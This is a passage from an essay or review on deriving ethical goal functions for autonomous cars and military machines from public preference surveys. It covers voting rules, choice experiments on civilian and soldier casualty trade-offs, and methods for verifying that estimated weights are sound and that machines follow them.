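Another use of the Moral Machine data comes closer to MacAskill's original idea. In *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023) defined six principles: three versions of utilitarianism and three of deontology, which judges actions by duties and rights. One utilitarian principle, for example, is to save as many years of human life as possible. For 51,122 people who had answered all 13 dilemmas, they counted how often each person's choices fitted each principle. They then gave the principles seats in an imaginary parliament of 100 members, in proportion to the average results.

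The parliament decided each dilemma by majority vote, by Borda voting, or by letting the largest group decide alone. In the Borda version, members could also give an option zero points if their principle had no clear implication. Kuilman and colleagues counted how many of the six principles each decision respected or violated. Borda voting seemed to do better on average, but they declined to call it an improvement. The results varied widely between dilemmas, with a standard deviation of about one principle, and depended on how the researchers turned each theory into a formula. To count years of life, they assumed that every child was 10, every adult 35 and every older person 60. They left out virtue ethics because they could not formalise it well.

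The list of principles can also affect the outcome. Two of the utilitarian principles count lives and differ only in whether they include animals, so they always favor the same option in a dilemma without animals. Someone who saves the larger group adds support to both, and adding a third version would give the same idea even more weight.

Near-copies of an option cause similar trouble. Suppose one voter ranks left, brake, right, and another ranks brake, right, left. Braking wins under the Borda rule with 3 points, against 2 for left and 1 for right. Now the car's planner adds two slight variations of the left turn, and both voters rank them just below the original. Left gets 6 points and braking 5, so the car turns left. (The rankings come from Noothigattu and colleagues, who use them to show how removing options can change a winner.)

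### When one function contradicts everyone

Fitting an ordinary logit model to everyone's answers is already a way of combining their preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on this problem in language-model training, which also involves fitting scores to people's choices. If each option can have any score and the data cover every pair, the fitted scores rank the options exactly as the Borda rule would. The model therefore tends to favour options that most people find acceptable over options that some love and others hate.

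An ethical goal function has to calculate scores from attributes instead, which can lead to choices that nobody wants. Suppose everyone wants to save a minute, but 60% of people refuse to break any traffic rule to do so, while 40% don't care about traffic rules. A badly designed survey asks only about saving a minute by committing a small infraction and saving a minute by committing a large one. In both tasks, 60% refuse. Since the size of the infraction makes no difference, a linear logit gives infractions a weight of zero and accounts for the refusals by giving the minute saved a negative weight. A car with these weights would choose the slower of two legal routes.

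Averaging individual weights can't cause this failure, because if everyone gives one option a higher score, the average does too. Asking equally often about two legal routes would also correct the example, but good coverage is not always enough. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that a linear function fitted by the logit method can contradict a unanimous preference even if the data include everyone's view of every pair. It can also contradict the majority when another linear function would agree with the majority on every pair. They designed a rule that avoids both failures as long as each person's ranking fits some linear function. The rule fills the ranking from the top. Among the options that a linear function can put in the next place without contradicting a unanimous preference, it picks the one that beats the most other options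 by majority.

People's rankings may not fit any linear function. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give an example with three options at 0, 1 and 2 on a single scale. If these are speeds of 30, 40 and 50 km/h, a linear function must put either the slowest or the fastest first, even if everyone prefers 40. Adding the square of the speed would solve this case, but Nasipuri and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Hollender and Kraiczy that such curves do not prevent these failures in general. Hollender and Kraiczy also found that unanimous preferences are respected if the comparisons point evenly in all directions, although majority preferences may not be. This is encouraging for choice experiments, whose designers choose which comparisons to include.

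Nasipuri and colleagues add a small correction to each option's linear score and look for the smallest corrections that make the scores respect unanimous and majority preferences. These corrections don't help with new options, so a second version of the method also improves the linear part. On one set of real answers, this linear part violated 16% fewer of those preferences than an ordinary logit. With any method, researchers can easily check a fitted function against the tasks on which nearly everyone agreed, and this would catch the worst cases.

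### Whose preferences count

Baum divides the problem into three questions: whose views count (standing), how to measure those views, and how to combine them. He argues that designers cannot leave these questions to the machine, because it needs the answers before it can start learning from people.

Standing, meaning whose preferences count, can matter more than any voting rule. A car that learns only from its passengers may drive fast to suit them and use more energy, which harms everyone else. Baum cites a study in which the energy efficiency of automated vehicles varied by 13% depending on how they were programmed. Elections and surveys usually leave out children, although about a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and nobody can survey future generations. A proxy could answer on their behalf, but someone would have to choose the proxy.

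How a system measures preferences can change the result, even for one person. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will hurry, while one that learns from her answers to a questionnaire will save energy. Combining views is hardest when people refuse to trade one value against another. If one person believes that heavy pollution must never be allowed and another that nobody may restrict how people drive, each belief has in effect an infinite weight, so a designer who caps the weights misrepresents both people.

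Baum concludes that designers still have to make ethical decisions when they ask society, and that they might do just as well to choose an ethical view directly. This goes too far, because deciding who may vote imposes much less than deciding the result, and Baum grants that asking people may reduce how much designers impose. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) starts from much the same three questions and treats them as a reason to use voting theory, where they have long been studied.

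The best argument for giving authority to the public is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Another argument is that crowds make better moral decisions than individuals. Baum points out that this second argument requires an independent standard of what is better, and anyone who had such a standard could build it into the machine without a survey. The first argument requires no such standard, but it doesn't entitle the majority to treat everyone else however it likes.

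Experts know more, and they may think harder about their answers. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. Its voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 questions, and their models predicted about 90% of their choices. Surveying the people involved works well when an organisation can list them, but a car can affect anyone who uses a street. It is also doubtful that expertise in ethics qualifies someone to set everyone's weights. Baum mentions the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that it is wrong to have children. The case for relying on experts is stronger when they estimate the consequences of an action or try to reproduce the public's preferences. Aliman and Kester allow the latter, and a survey can show whether the experts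 succeeded.

Elands et al. and Reed et al. give the decision to the legislature. Voters can remove legislators, courts can review their laws, and a law can protect people whom a majority would sacrifice, as the German rule on age does. Legislatures also don't give everyone standing, since children, foreigners and future generations do not vote for them. They also depend on earlier decisions about how to combine votes. For example, each American state has two senators regardless of its population, a rule that was meant to protect small states and gives their residents extra influence.

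Even so, a legislature has a better claim to settle these questions than a research team or a manufacturer. Besides the final weights, it would have to decide whom to survey, how to put different groups on a common scale and how much protection to give minorities. It should also do so before anyone analyses the answers. In the Dutch example, an official who had seen the data could have determined whether the scheme was adopted or rejected by choosing between two reasonable scales.

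## Choice experiments on military trade-offs

Elands and colleagues announced choice experiments to find weights for the goal functions of military machines. TNO does not appear to have published any results from them, and the ethical goal function it later funded is for cars. Other researchers have asked the public, soldiers and experts about autonomous weapons and the conduct of war. Their results show how far research on military trade-offs has progressed, although these researchers were not trying to produce weights for a machine.

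### Designing a weapon on a budget

In *Autonomous military systems beyond human control*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues (2024) asked 1,980 Australians to improve two machines, a mine-clearing submarine and a bomb-dropping drone. They used participatory value evaluation, a method developed to measure how much society values government policies. Participants see what each feature does and costs, then choose a package within a budget, which in this survey covered at most about a quarter of the options. According to UNSW Canberra, a cost meter went into the red when a design became too expensive.

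Unlike the answer to an ordinary choice task, a package also depends on prices. Suppose a respondent has 10 points to spend on these features (the numbers are invented):

| Feature | Cost | Value to the respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | 7 | 7 |
| Video recording | 5 | 5 |
| Emergency radio | 5 | 4 |
| Extra battery | 3 | 1 |

She buys the recording and the radio, which together are worth 9 to her. She values human approval most, but buying it would leave only enough for the battery, and those two together are worth 8. If human approval cost 5, she would buy it with the recording.

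Researchers can learn more from a package than from an ordinary pick, because the respondent prefers it to everything else she could afford. To turn packages into weights, they need a model that accounts for the prices. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues instead clustered participants who chose similar designs, so their percentages show which features people bought at the given prices but don't measure how much people valued those features.

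The submarine could already detonate a mine by itself when it was 99% sure it had found one. Participants used sliders to add human control, sonar sensors, batteries, or parts from Australia and its allies. Only 7% wanted the submarine to ask permission every time, while 61% wanted it to ask when it was less than 99% certain and 31% left it fully autonomous. The 31% is probably too high, because it includes a cluster of about 9% of participants who hardly moved any slider, perhaps because of technical trouble or lack of interest. Without them, it would be about a quarter.

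A certainty threshold contains an exchange rate. Let $p$ be the submarine's certainty, $H$ the harm from a wrong detonation and $C$ the cost of asking, for example in delay. If the person it asks always catches a mistake, the submarine should act alone when

$$(1-p)H < C$$

A threshold of 99% therefore implies that a wrong detonation is 100 times as bad as having to ask. A threshold of 95% would imply 20 times, and 99.9% 1,000 times. Participants could not choose either of these thresholds, so their answers do not show which ratio they wanted.

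For the drone, which hit its intended target in 98% of cases, participants bought or declined seven features. They most often bought video recordings of bombings (40%), an emergency communication system (39%), extra battery power (32%) and human-assisted decision making (28%). Some participants wanted more human control over the drone than over the submarine, explaining that a drone drops bombs where people live, whereas a mistake deep underwater endangers few. But Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues warn that the results are hard to compare because the two tasks also differed in format and features.

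They conclude that a focus on human control may overlook other things the public cares about, such as reliability. They also contrast the designs with answers to a direct question, in which 33% of participants opposed developing technologies that can detect and strike a target by themselves. Three quarters of these opponents would support the technologies if they were better than humans at the task, leaving 8% of all participants opposed.

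The participants' written explanations show that weights derived from such designs can misrepresent what people value. The researchers had included video recordings to represent accountability, but participants more often wanted recordings so that they could check that the drone had hit the right target or help engineers improve it. Using the popularity of recordings as a weight on accountability would therefore confuse accountability with these other concerns.

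### The same deaths, a different attacker

Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2019), in *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, presented a single drone attack and varied only the description of the drone. The drone is protecting a supply convoy near Mosul when it destroys an approaching vehicle, killing four armed people and five children playing nearby. In one version a human operates the drone, in another it is autonomous, and in a third it is autonomous and "weighs the pros and cons" before attacking. Participants rated statements about the attack from 0 to 100.

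The 239 participants from the Dutch Ministry of Defence, 149 of them military personnel, rated the human-operated drone 36 for respecting human dignity and the autonomous versions 28 and 24. Their trust fell from 41 to 30. Among 294 civilians recruited online, ratings for dignity and trust hardly differed between the versions, but both groups found the autonomous drones more worrying.

The result of the attack was the same in every version, so these differences support Aliman and Kester's view that people also judge who acted and how. It is less clear that a machine's goal function should include anxiety, which Verdiesen and colleagues concede is an emotion and not a moral value. Their samples were also far from representative, since defence staff passed the survey on to one another and 227 of the 239 were men. Because the number of deaths never changed, the ratings cannot show how many deaths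 people would accept for any purpose.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology later tested whether discussion changes such judgements. In two online panels, experts from defence, policy, industry, research and an NGO considered a weapon system protecting soldiers clearing bombs from a road. They ranked the system's possible responses to seeing people aim weapons at the soldiers, discussed the values at stake, and ranked the options again. In the 12 usable sets of answers, a system that only warned the soldiers ranked first both times, followed by systems that asked permission to attack. The only two options that changed places both let the system attack without permission. After the discussion, the experts found such an attack more acceptable if the system had identified everyone as a member of an opposing group with 99% confidence.

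The researchers took this as evidence that discussion changes which alternatives people find acceptable. The evidence is weak because there were only 12 participants and no comparison group that ranked the options twice without a discussion. The discussion is more useful to someone designing a choice task. A computer vision expert thought 99% was too unreliable, while military personnel thought it made the system more reliable. If respondents understand a level so differently, its weight will partly reflect their technical knowledge.

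### How many civilians for a soldier?

An experiment described by OpenGlobalRights comes closer to measuring an exchange rate between soldiers' and civilians' lives. Americans compared an artillery strike that would kill 200 Afghan civilians with a more discriminating door-to-door assault that would cost American lives. 50.5% preferred the assault when the strike would save 5 American soldiers, but nearly three quarters preferred the strike when it would save 50.

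The even split at 5 soldiers implies that the typical respondent valued one American soldier as much as about 40 Afghan civilians, assuming the assault harmed no civilians. But this rate is unreliable for other numbers. A logit model that gives every soldier the same weight can match both results, yet it predicts that about 46% of people would choose the strike even if it saved no soldiers. The first few soldiers probably mattered much more to people than later ones, which a linear model cannot represent.

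Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, added the chance of success. They had 1,046 Americans choose between strikes on a Chinese or Russian weapons factory. Each strike had a 95% or 65% chance of destroying the factory, used one of six types of weapon, and killed "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people. The number of deaths influenced their choices most. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?*, respondents preferred less deadly strikes even if these were less likely to succeed.

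Allison and colleagues avoided exact death tolls partly because nobody is likely to know them in advance and precise numbers can numb people. Those are good reasons in a study of public opinion, but a machine needs a number, rather than a word like "many", to multiply by a weight.

The type of weapon also mattered when deaths and the chance of success were equal. People liked cyber attacks best and nuclear weapons least, and 76% chose a non-nuclear strike with a lower chance of success over a nuclear strike with a higher one. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* explains that people associate types of weapon with things like escalation and loss of control. If a goal function already has an attribute for escalation, a separate weight on nuclear weapons might count the same fear twice.

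### At any cost?

Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon (2026), in *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*, asked 2,580 Ukrainians in the winter of 2024–25 to choose between strategies for the war. The strategies differed in military deaths, civilian deaths, the risk of a Russian nuclear strike, the territory Ukraine would give up and the country's political future. A mission goal function would need attributes much like these.

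The political outcome had by far the largest effect. A Russian-controlled government made people about 31 percentage points less likely to choose a strategy than full autonomy did, and giving up Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk made them about 12 points less likely. Where two strategies led to different political or territorial outcomes, more deaths or a higher nuclear risk changed the likelihood of choosing a strategy by less than 6 points. Deaths and nuclear risk mattered more where the outcomes were the same. Dill and colleagues conclude that Ukrainians still largely reject Russian control categorically, rather than weighing it against the deaths and nuclear risk of resisting.

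However, the results do not rule out a weighted sum. Dill and colleagues tested for proportionality by checking whether deaths deterred people less when a strategy promised a better outcome. They found no sign of this, but a weighted sum would not produce it either, since it subtracts the same amount for a death whatever the outcome. A weighted sum can also explain why costs matter less when outcomes differ. Suppose a logit model takes 0.5 points off a strategy for higher casualties. Support for the strategy falls from 50% to 38% if the alternative has an equal outcome, but only from 88% to 82% if the strategy's outcome is better by 2 points. A very large weight on independence could therefore explain much of the pattern.

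The responses to military death tolls are harder to reconcile with a fixed weight per death. Half of the respondents saw tolls between 6,000 and 24,000 over three months, and the other half saw tolls between 40,000 and 160,000 over a year. With a fixed weight, going from the lowest toll to the highest should have mattered more than six times as much to the second group, but it mattered about equally to both. The highest toll was four times the lowest in each case, so people may have reacted to the proportion instead of the number. A weight per death estimated from the first group would be more than six times as large as one estimated from the second.

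### The exchange rates a mission needs

Suppose a commander can attack a target from the air or send in soldiers. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Chance of success | Expected deaths of own soldiers | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air strike | 95% | 0 | 4 |
| Ground raid | 80% | 2 | 1 |

A simple mission goal function would be

$$U = m p - s d_{own} - d_{civ}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $d_{own}$ and $d_{civ}$ are the expected deaths, $s$ is the number of civilian deaths that count as much as the death of one soldier, and $m$ is the number that count as much as the success of the mission. The air strike scores higher if

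$$0.15m + 2s > 3$$

If soldiers and civilians count equally ($s = 1$), the machine chooses the air strike when success is worth more than about 7 civilian lives. If $s = 0.5$, success has to be worth more than about 13. With the rate of 40 from the artillery experiment, the machine chooses the air strike even if success is worth nothing.

No survey can give one value of $m$ for all missions, because rescuing hostages is worth more than destroying a truck. In the scheme of Elands and colleagues, the commander would set $m$ within any limits the legislature imposes, while $s$ belongs in the ethical goal function.

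The formula also treats four certain deaths and a 10% chance of 40 deaths as equally bad, and people may not agree. Researchers would have to offer people both options to find out. Allison and colleagues gave a chance of success but described the deaths as certain, and the attack in the convoy scenario had already happened. A choice task for a military mission should therefore vary the number of civilian deaths, their likelihood, and the chance that the system has misidentified its target. It should also specify what success would achieve.

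### Can a formula judge proportionality?

The law of war already requires weighing civilian harm against military gain. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated, but it sets no threshold for excessive harm.

Elands and colleagues prefer a weighted formula to rules alone. They note that armed forces already use algorithms for part of the work, such as estimating collateral damage. How these algorithms handle uncertainty may already affect commanders' decisions without anyone intending it.

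The main objection is that there may be no correct weight to find. In 2000, a committee advised the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia on NATO's bombing campaign. It thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to place the same relative values on military advantage and harm to civilians. It proposed relying on the judgement of a "reasonable military commander", and expected such commanders to agree in many clear cases but not always in close ones.

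This disagreement makes a single weight hard to defend, but a range could still be defensible. Suppose commanders and lawyers judge that the advantage of destroying a certain radar station could justify between 3 and 12 civilian deaths. A machine could discard every plan expected to kill more than 12 civilians and refer plans expected to kill between 3 and 12 to a person. A choice experiment could estimate the range by giving the same cases to many commanders and lawyers.

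A weighted sum is a poor substitute for the legal test for other reasons too. It could count money saved or a commander's better reputation in favour of an attack, although only concrete and direct military advantage counts under the law. Lawyers disagree about whether that advantage includes the safety of one's own soldiers. The law also forbids deliberate attacks on civilians however large the benefit, so the compromises that most Americans accepted in the bombing dilemma of Guzmán and colleagues would be illegal. A mission goal function is therefore better suited to choosing among plans that have already passed the legal tests than to replacing those tests.

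### The public, soldiers or lawyers

The best reason to ask the public is that a democracy's armed forces use violence on the public's behalf, as Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues argue. Some of their participants objected that the questions were too technical for ordinary people. A more serious problem is that citizens may give very little weight to foreigners, as the artillery experiment suggests. The answers also depend on who takes part. Petrova (2026) reports in *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* that views divide along American-style political lines, with conservatives accepting more unintended civilian deaths than liberals, whether the countries at war are real or fictional.

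Soldiers understand better what a plan involves, but $s$ is the value placed on their own lives, so they have both a strong claim to a say and an equally strong interest in the result. Lawyers can tell researchers which considerations the law allows and which plans it rules out. However, legal training does not prepare them to judge what a mission is worth, and the law does not settle what "excessive" means.

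It makes sense to ask each group about what it knows. Lawyers could check the attributes and set the limits, and commanders could judge the military value of success. The public and soldiers could both answer choice tasks about $s$, so that the legislature can see how much their answers differ before it chooses a value.

This still leaves out the civilians who live where the machine would operate. Dill and colleagues showed that researchers can survey a population at war, but they asked Ukrainians about their own country's defence. A foreign army would find it much harder to get honest answers from the people it might bomb.

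## Verification: whether the function was estimated correctly and the machine follows it

Verification uses methods from choice modelling to test the estimated weights and methods from computer science to test whether the machine acts on them.

### Recovering known weights

Researchers can test an estimation method by choosing a set of weights, simulating respondents who use them, and checking whether the method recovers those weights from the simulated answers. This test, called parameter recovery, catches mistakes such as a reversed sign and shows whether the choice tasks provide enough information to estimate the weights.

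Chorus and colleagues ran such a test for the version of their Dutch road model with four separate taboo penalties. They set each of the four attribute weights and four penalties to −1 and simulated 600 answers to each of the 16 schemes, 9,600 in all. The estimates ranged from −0.74 to −1.07, each within two standard errors of the true value.

The same model failed on the 1,584 real answers, partly because there were so few. In the simulation, the penalties had standard errors of about 0.15. Standard errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of answers, so with a sixth of the data they would be about 0.37. A penalty of −0.44, the size that Chorus and colleagues later estimated for their single generic penalty, would then be hard to distinguish from zero. The estimates were also highly correlated, even in the simulated data. A penalty for trading deaths against tax looks much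 like a larger weight on deaths combined with a smaller weight on tax, and separating the two takes many answers.

Simulated respondents are also easier to analyse than real ones. The simulated respondents here all had the same weights and used exactly the formula that the researchers fitted, whereas the commuters differed from one another and may not have thought in terms of penalties at all. Parameter recovery shows that a method works if the model is true, but it doesn't test whether the model is true.

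A more demanding version of the test would use the planned number of respondents, plausible weights and hundreds of simulated data sets. It would probably have shown in advance that the 12 critical tasks in the vehicle experiment by Gros and colleagues were too few to estimate 14 differences between levels.

### Predicting the answers of strangers

The fitted weights should also predict answers that were not used to fit them. *Choice modelling in the age of machine learning* (2021) cites a review in which 92% of studies reported how well a model fitted the data used to estimate it, but only 18% reported a comparable test on other data.

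Researchers should test a choice model on respondents whose answers were all held back from estimation, because most of the people affected by an ethical goal function will never have taken the survey. Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Model fit vs prediction performance*, imagine two equally common types of people. One type picks the first of two options 90% of the time and the other picks it 10% of the time. The best prediction for a stranger is a 50% chance of picking the first option, but once someone has picked it, the chance that they will pick it again is 82%. A model can therefore do well on held-out answers from people whose other answers were used to estimate it, and still do no better than chance on new people.

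Hess and van Cranenburgh found the same problem in real data on 11,022 trips by 373 people. A mixed logit, in which weights vary from person to person, fitted the data 986 log-likelihood points better than a plain logit. Yet for people left out of the fitting, it assigned an average probability of 0.739 to the means of transport they actually used, compared with 0.778 for the plain logit. The mixed logit fitted better mainly because it captured how similar each person's choices were to one another, which doesn't help predict a stranger's choice. It predicted better than the plain logit when it could use a person's own earlier trips, so it may suit a machine that learns from one owner.

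In the travel data, the mixed logit lost its advantage in predicting single choices somewhere between 10 and 15 choices per person. Each commuter in the Dutch road experiment gave 16 answers, which is a reason for caution about the mixed logit's better fit there.

Simulation can help explain such a result. Hess and van Cranenburgh treated their fitted mixed logit as the truth, simulated 20 sets of trips from it and fitted the model again. On the simulated data, fitting the model to each person's whole series of choices made it worse at predicting single choices, by an average of 34 log-likelihood points and never more than about 46. On the real data, the loss was 242 points, so the real travellers did not behave as the model assumed. *Check yourself before you wreck yourself* (2018) proposes a general procedure for using simulated choices to find what a fitted model fails to capture.

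Holding back data is not a complete safeguard. *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data* (2024) shows that models usually look better than they are when related observations are in both the training data and the test data. Testing a model on held-out people who answered the same tasks as everyone else also doesn't show how well it predicts answers to new tasks, and the vehicle model's test has this weakness. Researchers who try twenty models and keep the one with the best test result are partly selecting for luck. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) therefore stresses the value of collecting new test data and repeating earlier studies.

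The predicted probabilities need checking too. A model is well calibrated if, among options with 70% predicted support, actual support averages about 70%. The table groups the 16 Dutch schemes by the support the linear model predicted.

| Predicted support | Number of schemes | Average prediction | Average actual support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 5 | 73% | 71% |
| 20–50% | 5 | 32% | 33% |
| Under 20% | 6 | 8% | 7% |

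The averages match closely, but errors within a group can cancel out. The top group includes the scheme described earlier, which had 56% predicted support and 46% actual support. The comparison also uses the same answers the researchers used to fit the model, and a logit automatically matches many averages in the data it is fitted to. Good calibration among new respondents would be stronger evidence.

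### Larger changes than anyone was asked about

A model can pass all these tests and still be unreliable for larger changes. The Dutch schemes changed car tax by only €300, but the linear model predicted 73% support for giving every car owner €3,000 a year even if this led to 50 more deaths. A model in which the value of money grows with the square root of the amount makes exactly the same predictions for all 16 schemes, but in that model €3,000 counts only about 3.2 times as much as €300, instead of 10 times.

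But for the €3,000 scheme, it predicts only 0.3% support if the effect of deaths stays proportional. To find out which is right, the researchers would have to ask about larger amounts, because more responses to the original questions could not show this.

One of the data sets that Hess and van Cranenburgh used, a survey about COVID-19 vaccines, includes a task of this kind. The survey's last task combined long waits for the free vaccines with high fees for the paid ones, near the edge of what the survey covered. The free vaccines got 72% of the choices in this task, compared with 62% in the others. The researchers held the task back as a test. Since everyone saw the same task, it mainly tests whether a model predicts the overall shares. An experiment for a goal function could hold back several such tasks, each extreme in a different way.

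### Proving that a machine keeps to its priorities

A machine given the right weights may still fail to use them. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes how formal verification can help. In model checking, its most popular form, a program examines every possible run of a system to check whether a stated property always holds.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applies model checking to a component called a consequence engine. The engine simulates each action available to a robot, keeps those least harmful to humans, and from these keeps those least harmful to the robot. The robot then takes the remaining action that brings it closest to its goal.

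The researchers gave the engine four abstract actions. Each could have any combination of four results: a human falls into a hole, the robot falls in, a human collides with something, or the robot does. That makes 16 combinations per action and 65,536 for all four together. The model checker covered them all and proved, for example, that the engine selects an action that puts a human in the hole only if every other action would too.

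Dennis and colleagues also placed the engine in a simulated grid of 25 squares, with a hole in the middle and two humans who might walk towards it. They proved that if the robot detected a human in danger and had a safe path to that human, the human never fell in. Yet one of the two humans fell in with a probability of about 72%. The robot's first move took it to a far corner, which left the hole between it and that human. The engine evaluates only one action ahead, so it could not account for this.

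The proof shows that the engine followed its stated order of priorities throughout. The same method could equally well prove that a robot always puts itself before humans. Dennis and colleagues note that somebody else has to decide on the priorities.

A goal function with a few levels per attribute is easy to check in this way. A program could go through all 8.4 million pairs of profiles in the vehicle experiment and confirm that the car's software selects the action the function ranks higher. It could also test requirements set by a legislator, such as never preferring a more serious traffic violation if all else is equal. The fitted weights for critical situations would fail this test, because they penalise a minor infraction more than a moderate one.

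### Checking rules that work by degrees

*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) uses fuzzy rules, in which a statement can be partly true. In its example, a patient refuses medicine, and a care robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again immediately. The robot rates the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition from 0 to 10. A severity score might count as "medium" to a degree of 0.9. The rules turn these degrees into a level of risk, and the level of risk into an action.

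Dyoub and Lisi split the rules into 12 simple ones and translated these into a Petri net, a diagram of conditions and the steps that connect them. They checked it for missing links, contradictions, loops and duplicates, and found none.

They then compared the rules with a reference model based on expert advice and found that the rules ignored the long-term consequences of not taking the medicine. The structural check could not detect this, because rules can be consistent about the factors they contain while omitting others.

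After the researchers added the missing factor, one of two test cases still failed. The reference model required a degree of more than 0.70 for "try again later", but the rules gave 0.64. The published calculation appears to leave out the last rule's certainty factor of 0.8. Including it would lower the result to 0.51. Even perfectly certain inputs would then give only 0.64, so the rules could never have met the requirement in this kind of case.

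### Choosing which situations to test

Charisi and colleagues think a formal proof for an entire complex system is unrealistic, especially if parts of it learn from data. Engineers can prove properties of the core and test the rest, but each test may require an expensive simulation or trial. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing the tests.

The method has two levels. One model learns how a scenario, such as the layout of buildings around a fire, leads to measured outcomes, such as fire damage. Another model learns from comparisons between pairs of outcomes how somebody judges them. Both are Gaussian processes, a type of model that gives a margin of uncertainty with each prediction. The computer looks for new scenarios $x$ with a high value of

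$$V(x) = I_{outcomes} + \mathbb{E}\left[I_{judgements} + h(y)\right]$$

Here $I$ stands for the information a test is expected to provide about the outcomes or the judgements, $y$ for the outcomes, and $h(y)$ for the score the judge would probably give them. The method therefore favours scenarios that are informative, matter to the judge, or both.

OpenAI's language model GPT-4o was the judge. In one case study, the computer varied 40 settings of an electricity grid, and GPT-4o was prompted to put service to neglected areas first and cost second. In another, a drone had to decide where to spray fire retardant, and GPT-4o was prompted to prefer scenarios with heavy chemical damage and a high risk of the fire spreading, because the aim was to find difficult tests.

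SEED-SET found higher-scoring scenarios than random selection, a single-level model and two other adaptive methods did. Parashar and colleagues report up to twice as many optimal test cases and 1.25 times the coverage of the possible scenarios. The single-level model did fairly well on a small grid but failed on the larger one. In the fire scenario, removing either the information terms or the score from the formula made results worse. Switching to another language model or rewording the prompt made little difference.

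These results show that the search works when somebody can state in advance what to look for. GPT-4o had the criteria in its prompt, and the researchers wrote their scoring formula to match, though not exactly. No human took part as a judge. For the grid, GPT-4o was supposed to consider cost only if two designs served neglected areas about equally well, to within 0.5 points, but the formula always subtracted half the cost. To take invented numbers, a design that scores 3 for service and costs 5 would win under the prompt's rule against one that scores 2 and costs 1, but lose under the formula. A separate ranking based on GPT-4o's own comparisons showed roughly the same trends as the formula.

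The only human data came from a study of travel between Sydney and Melbourne. GPT-4o was given information about 12 real travellers and then selected which of two invented travellers was more likely to fly. The ones it selected had much higher incomes than the real air travellers and an average waiting time of 87, compared with 47. Parashar and colleagues attribute the differences to their simulator. Whatever the cause, the comparison offers little support for using a language model in place of people.

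### Do the judges stay honest and consistent?

SEED-SET assumes that users report their preferences truthfully and that these preferences stay fixed. The main experiments could not test either assumption because they used a language model in place of users. The model had no stake in the grid, and the prompt that set its criterion never changed.

In one experiment, GPT-4o had to find a fair compromise between four imaginary parties with an interest in the grid. When the utility operator listed cost among its concerns, the method selected much cheaper designs that served neglected areas less well. This suggests that honesty matters, because a real operator could shift the tests in its favour by overstating its concerns.

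Changing preferences could cause the same problem for SEED-SET as for adaptive surveys, because it also uses earlier answers to choose its tests. The form of the preferences also matters. Keswani and colleagues simulated people who followed if-then rules, such as giving priority to any patient over 50, and tried to learn their preferences with a weighted sum. Adaptive questions had little or no advantage over random ones in this case. SEED-SET's models are more flexible, so this problem should affect them less.

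SEED-SET also needs a complete list of relevant outcomes before testing starts, and Parashar and colleagues concede that the tests can be inaccurate without one. A list can easily miss something, as the care robot's rules show.

For a car, a fitted goal function could replace the language model as the judge. The search would then look for situations in which the car's behaviour scores worst by the public's weights. It would not show how often these situations occur, because it deliberately targets bad cases. Engineers would need a representative sample of ordinary driving to estimate that.

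### From the right weights to the wrong action

The function receives only the machine's estimate of a situation, which may be wrong. Charisi and colleagues point out that there are many ways to turn continuous sensor readings into the distinct categories a reasoning system needs. In the critical vehicle model, harming someone aged 20 to 49 scores 1.44 points worse than harming someone aged 50 to 70. Mistaking a 49-year-old for a 50-year-old therefore changes the score by more than the 1.15-point difference between a death and a severe injury. The car could reduce such jumps by averaging over the possible ages. Responsibility has a larger effect, up to 1.89 points, and cameras often cannot show who caused a dangerous situation.

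In the SEED-SET fire simulation, the drone always flew the same circle and the museum was always outside its view, so its flight would have been the same whatever weight was placed on protecting museums.

Predictions can also fail. Dennis and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which a similar engine controlled a small physical robot, with two other robots playing the humans. The robot rescued at least one of them in about 58% of runs. In the simulated grid, one of the two humans never fell in, but the grid was much simpler because the robot could reach any square in a single move. A proof about such a simple model does not establish how a machine will behave on a street.

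A machine that chooses the option with the highest predicted score tends to choose one that is overrated. Suppose a car compares 100 equally good paths, and each predicted score has an independent random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The path with the highest predicted score will be overrated by about 2.5 points on average, compared with about 0.6 if there are only two paths. Similar paths tend to have similar errors, so the real effect would be smaller, but comparing more paths still gives the car more chances to choose an overrated one.

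The highest-scoring option may also be unlike anything respondents saw. The 30 vehicle tasks contained at most 60 of the 4,096 profiles, so a car would mostly meet new combinations even if every level were familiar. Engineers can program a machine to recognise outcomes outside the tested range and ask a person what to do. A car in an emergency has no time to ask, so it needs a cautious default rule.

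Charisi and colleagues propose an "ethical black box" that records the internal states behind a machine's ethical decisions. If it stored the perceived attribute levels, predicted results and scores, investigators could recalculate a decision after an accident and find the step that went wrong. But they would find no faulty step if the machine had perceived and predicted everything correctly and then chosen an outcome too extreme for the survey's weights to be valid.

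## Validation: whether the function is the right one

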